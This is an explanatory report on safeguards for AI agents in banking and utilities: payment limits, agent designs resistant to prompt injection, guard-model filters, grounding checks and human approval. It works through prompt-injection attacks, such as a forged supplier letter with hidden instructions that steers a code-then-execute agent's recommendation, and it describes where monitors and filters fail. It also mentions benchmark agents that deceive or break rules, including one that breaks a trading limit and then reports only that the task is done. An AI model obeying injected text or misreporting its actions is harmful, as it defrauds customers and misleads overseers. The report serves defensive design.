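| 1 | $9,000 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | $18,000 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 3 | $27,000 | Allowed | Refused |
| 10 | $90,000 | Allowed | Refused |

How well a daily limit works depends on how the system counts payments. If the total resets at midnight, the agent can send $18,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $18,000 at 12:10 a.m. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this. Ten simultaneous requests may all pass if the system checks each one before recording the others, so it has to reserve the money as part of the check. The bank also has to decide whose payments to add together. A separate limit for each recipient wouldn't stop an agent from paying ten different accounts, and a separate limit for each agent wouldn't stop five agents from following the same forged instruction.

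A cumulative limit caps the loss from theft but doesn't prevent it. If nobody looks at the account over a three-day weekend, a thief could take up to about $75,000 under this limit. The bank can set the limit based on how much it could afford to lose before someone notices.

The bank can require one person's approval for payments above a certain amount and two people's approval above a higher amount. The second approver must not be the person who made the request, and the agent must not be able to act as either. Both should see the amount and account number from the payment system, because the model's summary may repeat forged details. These controls don't ensure that people review the requests carefully.

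The payment-investigation assistant can't send money, but it can hold payments, so it also needs a cumulative limit. If a false note led it to flag a large employer's account as fraudulent, it could freeze thousands of wage payments in minutes, each with a valid 24-hour hold. With a cap of, say, 20 holds an hour, any further suspicious payments would go to investigators. The bank would have to raise the cap during a real wave of fraud, and a person should make that decision.

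### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

Limits on payments and equipment apply when the agent tries to act. Developers can also design the agent so that untrusted text has little influence on which actions it attempts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs, each of which makes the agent somewhat less useful.

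| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developers didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Steps that depend on what the text says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't split into separate documents |
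| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without seeing outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Plans that depend on the meaning of the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on the outside text | Steps that the program didn't provide for |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its final answer | Answers that follow the user's exact wording |

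*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a design similar to the action selector for a detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. At first, the assistant would only read data. Later it could suggest a few pre-approved commands, such as resetting certain circuit boards, with fixed limits on the commands' settings. The operator would see the exact operations before confirming, and software would still block the command if the equipment was in the wrong state.

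Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), as an example of the code-then-execute design. Suppose an investigator opens the case of the $84,000 payment to Harrow Valves and types, "Check the account in the supplier's letter against our register, and recommend release if they match." Under this design, the model turns her request into a short program before any software opens the letter:

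```
letter  = open_letter(case)
claimed = reader(letter, "account number")
known   = supplier_register("Harrow Valves")
if claimed == known:
    recommend("release")
else:
    recommend("specialist")
```

Here `reader` is a second model with no tools. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to email the customer's account history to a stranger, the reader may follow it but can only return text as the account number. No line of the program sends an email, so none goes out, even if nobody detects the attack.

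The thief can still lie about the values. The payment is going to his account, which ends in 9026, but the register shows 4417. If his letter gets the reader to return 4417, the numbers match and the program recommends releasing the money to him. He would not have added an action, but he would have controlled which of the two permitted recommendations the program makes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out a similar weakness in an email assistant, where a malicious calendar entry can't add steps but can change the text of the message.

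Comparing the register with the account number in the payment record would fix this mistake, because the thief's letter can't alter that record. A written program makes such mistakes easier to find, because a reviewer or another program can trace where each value came from. A bank could also reject any program that takes a payment's destination from an outsider's letter.

The lost functionality is most noticeable in open-ended work. An investigator can't type, "Read this email and do whatever is needed," because the model has to write its program before the email is read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same loss in a database assistant, which can't check whether query results answer the question if it never receives them. In a bank, the cases that don't fit a prepared program are often the unusual ones, where investigators would most like help.

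Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their designs by working through ten applications, but they don't measure attacks. This is enough for the narrow claim that the letter can't add a new action, because that follows from how the software runs the program. They also think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. If they are right, a bank would do better to build several narrow assistants than one general-purpose assistant.

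### When the AI system fails

When a check blocks an action, or the AI system stops working, operators need another way to do the job. CISA and its partners tell operators to give every AI-enabled process a fail-safe that returns it to ordinary automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch. Their safety and emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI system.

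Suppose a water utility uses AI to suggest pump speeds that save electricity. An ordinary controller, which has to keep the water in a tank between 2 and 4 metres deep, follows a suggestion only if it is less than a minute old and within the pump's normal range, and if the water is between 2.5 and 3.5 metres deep. Otherwise the controller uses its old rule, which turns the pump on below 2.5 metres and off above 3.5. It takes over without needing a message from the AI system, so it handles a crash or a cut cable as safely as a bad suggestion. The depth reading must come from a sensor that the AI system can't alter.

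Researchers have built few safeguards that limit what language models can change. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of their use in heating and cooling, found no study in which a model controlled high-risk equipment without human oversight. In four studies, models acted alone on low-risk tasks such as adjusting room temperatures for comfort. The review calls for programs that enforce limits, fixed backup controllers and independent sensor checks before models do more than advise, but it found none of these in current prototypes.

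Blocking an action can be unsafe. If one of the lines to the town already carries 110 MW, refusing every proposal leaves it overloaded until its protective equipment disconnects it, which would push more power onto the other two. The system therefore has to alert someone who can act when it refuses a proposal. A bank faces a similar problem if the payment-investigation assistant crashes on a Friday evening. If holds expire automatically, suspect payments go out on Saturday, but if they never expire, honest customers may wait until Monday for their money. The bank should probably send existing holds to an on-call investigator and let the older fraud rules screen new payments.

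Manual operation also takes people, and many organisations may not have enough. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from The IT Nerd's description of *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, which cites the survey.

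The IT Nerd gives neither the survey's date nor its sample size, so the figure is only a rough guide. Respondents were judging their own organisations, and some organisations that could not "fully" operate by hand might still keep up a reduced service. Running operations by hand is also a much bigger job than working without an assistant that only gives advice.

Even an advisory tool can become hard to do without if the operator cuts staff after installing it. Suppose a grid operator receives 200 outage requests a day and each takes 15 minutes to check by hand. That is 50 hours of work a day, enough for just over six coordinators on eight-hour shifts. If the operator has kept only three, they can check 96 requests a day, and 208 will be waiting after two days without the tool.

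CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the ability to run equipment manually. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, including vibration sensors and their own senses. The grid operator could switch the assistant off for a day every few months and count the requests left unfinished that evening.

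## Filters on prompts and answers

Banks and utilities filter the text that enters and leaves a model, in addition to using controls such as payment limits, because a model can make harmful mistakes without a tool call. For example, an assistant could tell a customer that a $12 monthly fee doesn't exist, which OCC examiners would treat as a consumer-protection problem.

### How a filter reaches a decision

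A filter needs a written policy, a way to score text against it, and a threshold. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, lists "redlines" such as promising guaranteed returns and asking for passwords. One breach fails the whole conversation. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) instead grades compliance from 0 to 5, which would let a bank treat a vague risk warning differently from help with money laundering.

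Simple rules can do some of the scoring. For example, software can look for 16-digit numbers that pass the checksum used on payment cards. Rules are fast and predictable, but they miss a forbidden idea in unfamiliar words. Operators therefore also use a guard model, a second language model that receives the policy and the text and estimates how likely the text is to break the policy. If the estimate, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, the software might apply two thresholds:

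- *s* below 0.3: pass the text
- *s* from 0.3 to 0.9: refer it to a person
- *s* above 0.9: block it

Lower thresholds catch more breaches but also stop more harmless text.

A guard model may receive the policy and still not apply it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that deleting the relevant rule or swapping it for another changed no guard model's accuracy. The models were probably recognising what violations usually look like. If a bank cut the longest hold its assistant may mention to customers from 24 hours to 12, a filter with this fault could keep passing answers that mention a 24-hour hold. The bank can test for the fault by giving the filter one of these answers under each rule and checking that the verdict changes.

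*SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading general models and five guard models designed for custom policies. All were far from reliable, especially when one rule depended on another or the policy defined a new concept. Checking one rule at a time helped, but a policy with 30 rules could then need 30 checks per message.

### About 10,100 alarms for 95 attacks

Suppose a bank's assistants receive 1,000,000 prompts a month, of which 100 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

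real alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than one in 100 of the 10,094 alarms is real, because attacks are so rare. This is the base-rate problem, which also affects scans for malicious model files. If *p* is the share of prompts that are malicious, *r* the share of those the filter catches and *f* the share of ordinary prompts it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

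Catching every attack would add only five real alarms, while halving *f* would remove about 5,000 false ones.

At five minutes per alarm, the bank would need 841 hours of review a month, the work of between five and six full-time staff. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) puts the cost of investigating a false alarm about a card payment at $25. At that price, the false alarms would cost about $250,000 a month, or $2,600 for each attack caught. Reading a prompt may well be cheaper than investigating a payment, but the bank would still spend nearly all of its review money on harmless prompts.

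Blocking flagged prompts automatically would avoid the review, but it would also block some legitimate questions, about one a week for an investigator who asks 20 questions a day.

The bank could raise the threshold instead. The table uses invented catch rates to show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
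|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% |

The high threshold needs only about 13 hours of review a month but lets 40 attacks through. That may be acceptable for an assistant that can only draft comments, because safeguards outside the model limit the damage. It would be harder to justify for one that can hold payments.

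A bank can also use a lower threshold where attacks are more common. If 100 of every 100,000 emails from outsiders are malicious, the original filter produces 95 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about one in 11 alarms is real.

Too many warnings can also make people ignore the real ones. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) found that some models warned too often about legitimate investments, and recommended setting a minimum and a maximum for warnings.

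Test scores can hide this because test sets usually contain a much higher share of violations than real traffic. If half the prompts in a test are malicious, 99% of this filter's alarms are correct.

### Bloomberg's test of general-purpose filters

Many general-purpose filters look for things like violence, hate and sexual content. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg tested whether such filters also work in finance.

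The researchers defined 14 risk categories for investment firms and their technology suppliers. Some, such as offensive language, defamation, personal information and prompt injection, would apply to almost any business. Others are specific to finance. "Financial services impartiality" covers recommending a trade or a broker, and "financial services misconduct" covers inside information, market manipulation and bribery. Two categories leave room for local law and for the rules of a particular product.

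The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which participants tried to make question-answering systems produce unsafe answers. The systems drew on retrieved material such as news and company filings. The researchers collected 10,400 prompts, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 answers, 772 of them unsafe. To measure false alarms, they added 649 ordinary business questions written by experts.

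They ran four openly available filters twice, first with each filter's own policy and then with Bloomberg's categories added to its instructions. Each cell below gives the two results in that order.

| Filter | Unsafe prompts caught | Unsafe answers caught | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7%, 2% | 1%, 0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22%, 23% | 12%, 13% | 0.2%, 5.2% |
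| AEGIS | 17%, 22% | 11%, 12% | 0.5%, 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10%, 35% | 2%, 25% | 0.0%, 32.8% |

With their own policies, the filters rarely flagged ordinary prompts but missed most unsafe text. Adding the financial categories made a large difference only to ShieldGemma, which then wrongly flagged 32.8% of ordinary prompts. Almost every set-up missed the question "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks large US companies).

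Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had tied the filters to their original categories, which would fit the later finding that guard models ignore the rule they receive. But the filters also did badly in a category they were built for, one covering subjects such as violence and weapons. Llama Guard 3's developers reported an F1 score of 0.94 on their own test, but the model scored 0.34 on Bloomberg's. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of violations caught), with 1 as a perfect score.

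A filter with a zero in the last column flagged none of the 649 questions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.46%, or 4,600 false alarms per million prompts.

The filters date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. Bloomberg's argument for writing a policy for each use does not depend on the filters' scores. For example, a general filter might flag an investment analyst's legitimate question about a company's history of child labour.

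### Confidential data

Across the eight set-ups, the filters caught 1% to 24% of prompts in Bloomberg's category for confidential disclosure, and 0% to 41% of prompts involving personal information. None of the filters was built mainly to catch such prompts. Simple rules would probably do better on card and passport numbers, which have a fixed format.

Confidential business plans have no such format. "Larch signs on the 14th" looks harmless unless the reader knows that Larch is the code name for a merger. The bank could add code names to the filter's rules, but then anyone who could read the rules would have a list of its secret deals. It is safer to keep the memo away from the model through permission checks and use the filter as a backup.

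### Advice that builds up over a conversation

US rules distinguish general financial education from a personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold a particular investment. Keywords don't reliably separate the two, because both mention the same funds and shares.

Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that she is 61 and can't afford losses. She asks how bond funds work, then which ones the bank sells. The chatbot lists three and adds that customers close to retirement often choose the first. A filter that checks each message separately might pass them all, even though together they steer her towards one product.

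Li, Williams and colleagues at the investment company BlackRock studied this problem in *Between the Lines* (2026), using conversations written by a language model. In some, each message moved closer to an explicit recommendation. In others, the advice emerged only from the conversation as a whole, and no single message would have triggered a filter. The models they used as judges did substantially worse on the second type, even with worked examples in their prompts.

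A separate language model supplied the reference labels, which is a weakness because deciding what counts as advice often takes legal expertise. A bank would need its own compliance staff to label some real conversations. Its filter would also have to read the whole conversation each time, which takes more computation than checking only the latest message.

### Filters and benchmarks built for finance

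Training a filter on financial rules seems to help. In *FinGuard*, a team led by Alibaba researchers (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derived 35 types of violation from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents. Financial experts then labelled 1,020 pairs of questions and answers. The best general model scored an F1 of 78.7 out of 100 on questions and 64.1 on answers. The team's filter scored 90.2 and 85.4, although it was about one-fiftieth the size.

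Answers were probably harder to judge because they were about 17 times as long as the questions, so one forbidden sentence could appear among many harmless ones. *ExpGuard* (2026), a filter for finance, medicine and law, also showed a larger gain on answers, beating a leading general filter by up to 15.3% on answers and 8.9% on prompts.

FinGuard had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same process. Nearly 73% of the test questions broke a rule, so the scores don't measure how many false alarms a bank would get from ordinary customers' questions. Dou and colleagues report that the filter can adapt to a new institution's policy using only the policy documents. A bank should check this claim with the same rule-change test.

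The labels also show why a bank needs to filter both prompts and answers. In 2.9% of the pairs, a harmless question received an answer that broke the rules, which a filter on prompts would miss. In 44.9%, the question broke a rule but the answer did not. Some of the answers came from models whose safety training had been removed, so these percentages do not predict rates in service.

*FinSafetyBench* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models themselves refuse improper requests. Its 1,881 requests cover 11 financial crimes and three kinds of ethical violation, and draw on court cases, mock exams for financial analysts and earlier datasets. Five general models refused nearly all the plain requests, while a finance-specific model, XuanYuan-13B, refused fewer. The high refusal rates are partly due to how the researchers built the test, since they kept only requests that one of the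 general models consistently refused. Filters are less effective against attackers who adapt to them.

Other benchmarks test agents' actions. *FinVault* (2026) gives agents databases they can change, with permission checks and audit logs. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) contains 828 simulated cases, about three-quarters of which involve deception or rule-breaking. A filter that checks only text could miss such violations, because an agent might break a trading limit and then write only that the task is complete.

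### How retrieval can make answers less safe

Retrieval can weaken a model's own refusals, leaving more unsafe answers for the filter to catch. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a companion study from Bloomberg, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and used a guard model to judge the answers. Eight of the 11 models became markedly less safe with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

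Harmful passages explained only part of the increase. The next table compares the share of unsafe answers without retrieval to the share when the model retrieved five passages and all were safe.

| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval, safe passages only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% |
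| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% |

Gemma's result is misleading, because it was poor at using documents and also refused 22% of harmless questions.

In one case, a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on avoiding pursuit. A bank's fraud manual could be misused in the same way, since a thief could learn from its warning signs what to avoid. Models also added harmful details from their own training, even when told to use only the passages provided. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

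These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions covered general harms rather than banking, so the rates may not apply to current assistants. An assistant should be tested with its search index connected, because a supplier's safety results for the model alone may not carry over. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) provides a dedicated test for such systems.

### Energy, water and nuclear power

There seems to be no public benchmark for prompt and answer filters in energy, water or nuclear power. The closest tests are of agents, and *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) lists several, including PowerAgentBench and a US Department of Energy testbed for agents in operational technology (OT). In another, NRT-Bench, testers sent a series of manipulative messages to teams of language models running a simulated nuclear control room, and the teams lost critical safety functions.

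These results suggest that filters could be useful in a control room, but they don't show how well any filter would work there. A language model's success at detecting attacks on the grid wouldn't show this either, because, as *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) points out, it doesn't make the surrounding agent secure.

A grid operator would have to build its own test. It could collect 300 ordinary questions from its coordinators and 100 examples of forbidden text, such as a request for the layout of a control network or an answer telling a crew that a line is safe to touch. The ordinary questions should include trade terms such as "dead bus" and "kill the feeder", which a general filter might wrongly flag. If the filter flags none of the 300 ordinary questions, its actual false-alarm rate is probably below 1%.

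### Wrong figures in financial answers

An answer can follow every rule about forbidden content and still contain a false number. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test based on company filings, lists several kinds of made-up content, including false figures, false facts about a company, and comparisons or trends that the evidence does not support.

The best recent measurements of hallucination come from *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools, on 230 real financial requests. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Depending on the combination, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinated, but 0.9% to 47.0% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim.

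The two ranges differ so much because each answer makes many claims. If each of *n* claims has an independent chance *h* of being hallucinated, the chance of at least one in the answer is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If the error rate per claim, *h*, is 1% and errors are independent, an answer with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. A bank should ask suppliers for the error rate per answer, because one wrong figure may mislead a customer.

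GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate per answer, with hallucinations in two of its 230 answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hallucinated in 41.7% of answers on one harness. Averaged across all 18 combinations, the share of answers with hallucinations rose from 12.2% for simple lookups to 19.6% for the most complex tasks.

The true error rates are probably higher, because Zhou and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated only if nothing in the agent's records supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. They did not count errors copied from a source or claims that nobody could verify. DeepSeek models checked the claims, and human experts agreed with about 92% of the verdicts they reviewed. That is good agreement, but a few mistakes could still change how the best systems rank.

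Finding the right data did not always prevent errors. Kimi K3 retrieved prices that implied shares in the toy company Pop Mart had fallen about 17% since the start of the year, but its answer gave a rise of 16.6%.

*K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a field test of a financial service that used retrieval, in which assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for errors of various kinds. Specialists examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224. If the remaining flagged answers had the same rate of hallucination, about 21.9% of all answers contained one. This estimate comes from one service, so it is not a general rate for current models.

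### Checking claims against the documents

A grounding check tests whether the retrieved documents support each claim in an answer. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes one for company filings. The check splits an answer into separate claims and matches each with a passage or table cell. It then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and rewrites those that lack support.

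Calculated figures need an extra step. Suppose an answer gives a company's gross margin as 62.4%, and the filing shows gross profit of $290 million on revenue of $500 million. No passage states the margin, so the software has to work it out:

290 / 500 = 58%

It would therefore reject the claim.

Guo and colleagues measured the share of claims that the evidence contradicted or did not support. On one set of questions, that share fell from 18.6% with GPT-4o alone to 3.6% with the full system. Across three sets, it fell by 78%. Some of the reduction came from better retrieval, but when every system received the same documents, the rate with the check was still 68% lower than with the strongest alternative.

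The share of correct answers rose much less, from 73.4% to 75.1% on the first set. Removing an unsupported claim does not supply the right answer, and an answer can also be wrong because it uses real figures from the wrong year.

The check was weakest on small errors. It caught only 71.4% of wrong values within 5% of the true one, which would include a $12.50 fee quoted as $12. Words such as "approximately" caused about half of its false alarms.

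In a four-week trial, 24 analysts used the system for 1,847 queries. Guo and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 6.1% and a miss rate of 3.8%. The true miss rate may be higher, because analysts could report only the errors they noticed.

Detection scores can also mislead. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, examined 15,443 pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers from a standard financial test. The hallucinated answers were more than twice as long on average, so a detector might score well partly by responding to length.

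The 78% reduction may not carry over to current models, which can make fewer false claims. In *AgenticFinBench*, 14.8% of GPT-6 Astra's claims were true but had no support in its records. A strict grounding check would flag all of these while catching very few false claims. Across the 18 combinations, between 43% and 91% of the unsupported claims were true. Sending such claims back for a source would be more useful than deleting them, though each extra search adds cost and delay.

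A grounding check also can't verify that the supporting document is genuine. It would find the forged Harrow Valves notice and mark the false account number as supported, unless the bank has it check account numbers against the supplier register.

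## Human approval

Filters and grounding checks miss some false answers, so banks and utilities often require a person to approve what a model proposes. In the Harrow Valves fraud, the investigator who decides whether to release the $84,000 is the last safeguard before the thief gets the money.

### Approval, supervision and later review

People can oversee a system before it acts, while it acts or afterwards. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* explains the terms that US bank examiners use for the first two. With a human in the loop, someone must review and approve the system's proposal before it does anything. A system with a human on the loop acts on its own while someone watches and can step in. In the third kind of oversight, someone checks completed actions and corrects the bad ones.

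| Form | Time it needs | Information it needs | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Enough to check every proposal before its deadline | The proposal and the original records behind it | To reject or change the proposal |
| Supervision with power to stop | Constant attention, and a reaction faster than the harm builds up | A live view of the system's actions | To halt the system without asking a manager |
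| Review afterwards | Hours or days | A full record of actions and their results | To reverse actions and change the system's permissions |

Supervision always lets some harm through. If an agent makes *r* wrong actions a minute, the supervisor takes *t*₁ minutes to notice and stopping the agent takes *t*₂ minutes, the number of wrong actions is

*r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

If an agent sends customers 30 wrong emails a minute, and the supervisor takes four minutes to notice and another minute to stop it, it will have sent 150.

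Reviewing an action afterward works when someone can still undo it. A manager can delete a wrong draft comment the next day, but can't undo an outage that has already overloaded a line. Reviewers can also save a lot of time by checking only a sample. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) says sampling may be enough for repetitive work such as AI-assisted reading of scanned text.

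### What regulators ask for

In its final guidance of October 2026, the FSB tells financial firms to set their own clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Greek outlet Infocom adds that the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

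For the payment-investigation assistant, a trigger might be any transfer to an account the customer has never paid before. The payment system should check for such transfers, just as it checks payment limits. The bank should also revisit its triggers whenever it changes the agent. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

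The OCC's framework for examiners focuses on the reviewer, who needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt what the system does, according to the National Law Review. An approval that amounts to clicking a button "will not necessarily provide meaningful oversight". PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports more bluntly that such a click doesn't count as real oversight.

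In the Harrow case, the investigator would need to know how supplier fraud works and to see the supplier register as well as the assistant's summary. She would also need enough time to review the case, and permission to keep the payment on hold without a manager's agreement. The bank has to decide for itself how many cases she can review properly in a day.

A record of approval is poor evidence of careful review. The OCC states that a human reviewed, edited and approved its AI-assisted framework, but that statement doesn't show how closely the person checked it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends logging when reviewers challenge or override a system. Its *Human review* also warns that poor reviewing can corrupt the AI system. This could happen if a bank fine-tuned its assistant on past approvals, since careless approvals would teach it that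 wrong proposals were right.

For industrial equipment, CISA and its partners advise operators to send an AI system's recommendations through their existing process for approving changes. They urge more caution when AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. If AI is rewriting the control logic, the agencies want points where a person can intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or an independent sensor gives a conflicting reading.

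Each intervention point can also produce false alarms. The agencies warn that these distract operators and may lead to further human error, so operators need to know what share of alarms are false. The agencies also argue that human oversight keeps staff in practice for emergencies. That seems doubtful if a coordinator only approves finished plans, because she gets very little practice at planning.

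### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied two kinds of resulting error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a coordinator approves an unsafe outage that the assistant recommended. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't report it.

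In one experiment, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and some without. Both groups could see the events on the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest experiment to bank work with a language model, involving 758 management consultants. In one part, consultants used financial data and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants working without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. On a separate set of tasks that suited the model, consultants did better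 with GPT-4.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, and they could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors given the errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the unaltered advice.

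Those averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered the doctors' scores on those cases by about 23 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced group fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from about 82% to 45%.

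No published randomised trial seems to have studied grid or plant operators who receive advice from a language model. The nearest evidence comes from an older type of decision aid. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Many didn't check its advice fully, and those who checked least were the ones likely to follow a false diagnosis. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though still not everything.

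These results support the view that trained people often accept wrong advice, but the percentages don't apply to a bank or control room. Investigators see similar cases every day and may learn where their assistant tends to fail, which the doctors had no chance to do. But the doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, and half of the altered group's advice was wrong. A working assistant makes errors much less often, and rare errors are easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

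How software presents advice also affects how people use it. CISA and its partners suggest that operators ask for explanations of AI outputs. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had more success with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. These designs reduced overreliance, but people liked them least. An investigator could likewise record her own view of a payment, at least a large one, before seeing the assistant's recommendation.

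### Two missed errors a day

Suppose a reviewer sees 200 proposals a day, 2% of them are wrong, and she catches half of the errors. If *N* is the number of proposals, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of errors she catches, then

missed errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) = 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2

Over 250 working days, she approves 500 wrong proposals. Even if she works eight hours without a break, she has 2.4 minutes for each proposal, about a fifth of the time the doctors had.

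A more accurate model may reduce missed errors less than expected. If its error rate falls to 1% and she still catches half of the errors, she will miss one a day. But if she catches only 30% because errors have become so rare, she will miss an average of 1.4 a day.

The bank can't work out her catch rate from her rejections alone. Two correct rejections a day could mean that she caught both of the day's errors, or two out of twenty. To find out, the bank can plant test errors, much as airport security software adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags.

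Suppose the bank plants five wrong proposals a day for 20 days and she catches 50 of the 100. Her estimated catch rate is 50%, and the true rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. If she also rejected 40 real errors in that time, the bank can estimate how many there were:

real errors = errors caught / catch rate = 40 / 0.5 = 80

About 40 therefore got through, or two a day. With only ten planted errors, the estimate would be far too rough to use, because catching five would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

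The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all obvious, such as a refund larger than the original payment, the reviewer will look better than she is. Planting also makes errors more common, from four a day to nine in this example, which may make her more alert than usual. The payment system must block planted proposals even if she approves them, or the test could send real money to the wrong account. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error, so the bank should also count how many correct proposals she rejects.

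### Reviewing fewer cases

The bank could instead send her only the 50 riskiest proposals, hold back a few others for spot checks, and let the remaining 145 or so go ahead without approval. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table ignores the spot checks and assumes that the 200 proposals contain four errors, and its catch rates are invented.

| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
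|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Riskiest 50, with more care | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Riskiest 50, with no more care | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Random 50, with more care | 1 | 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 |

She now has 9.6 minutes per case, but she will miss fewer errors only if the selection is good and she uses the extra time. If the 50 cases contain three-quarters of the errors, she has to catch more than two-thirds of those errors to do better than before.

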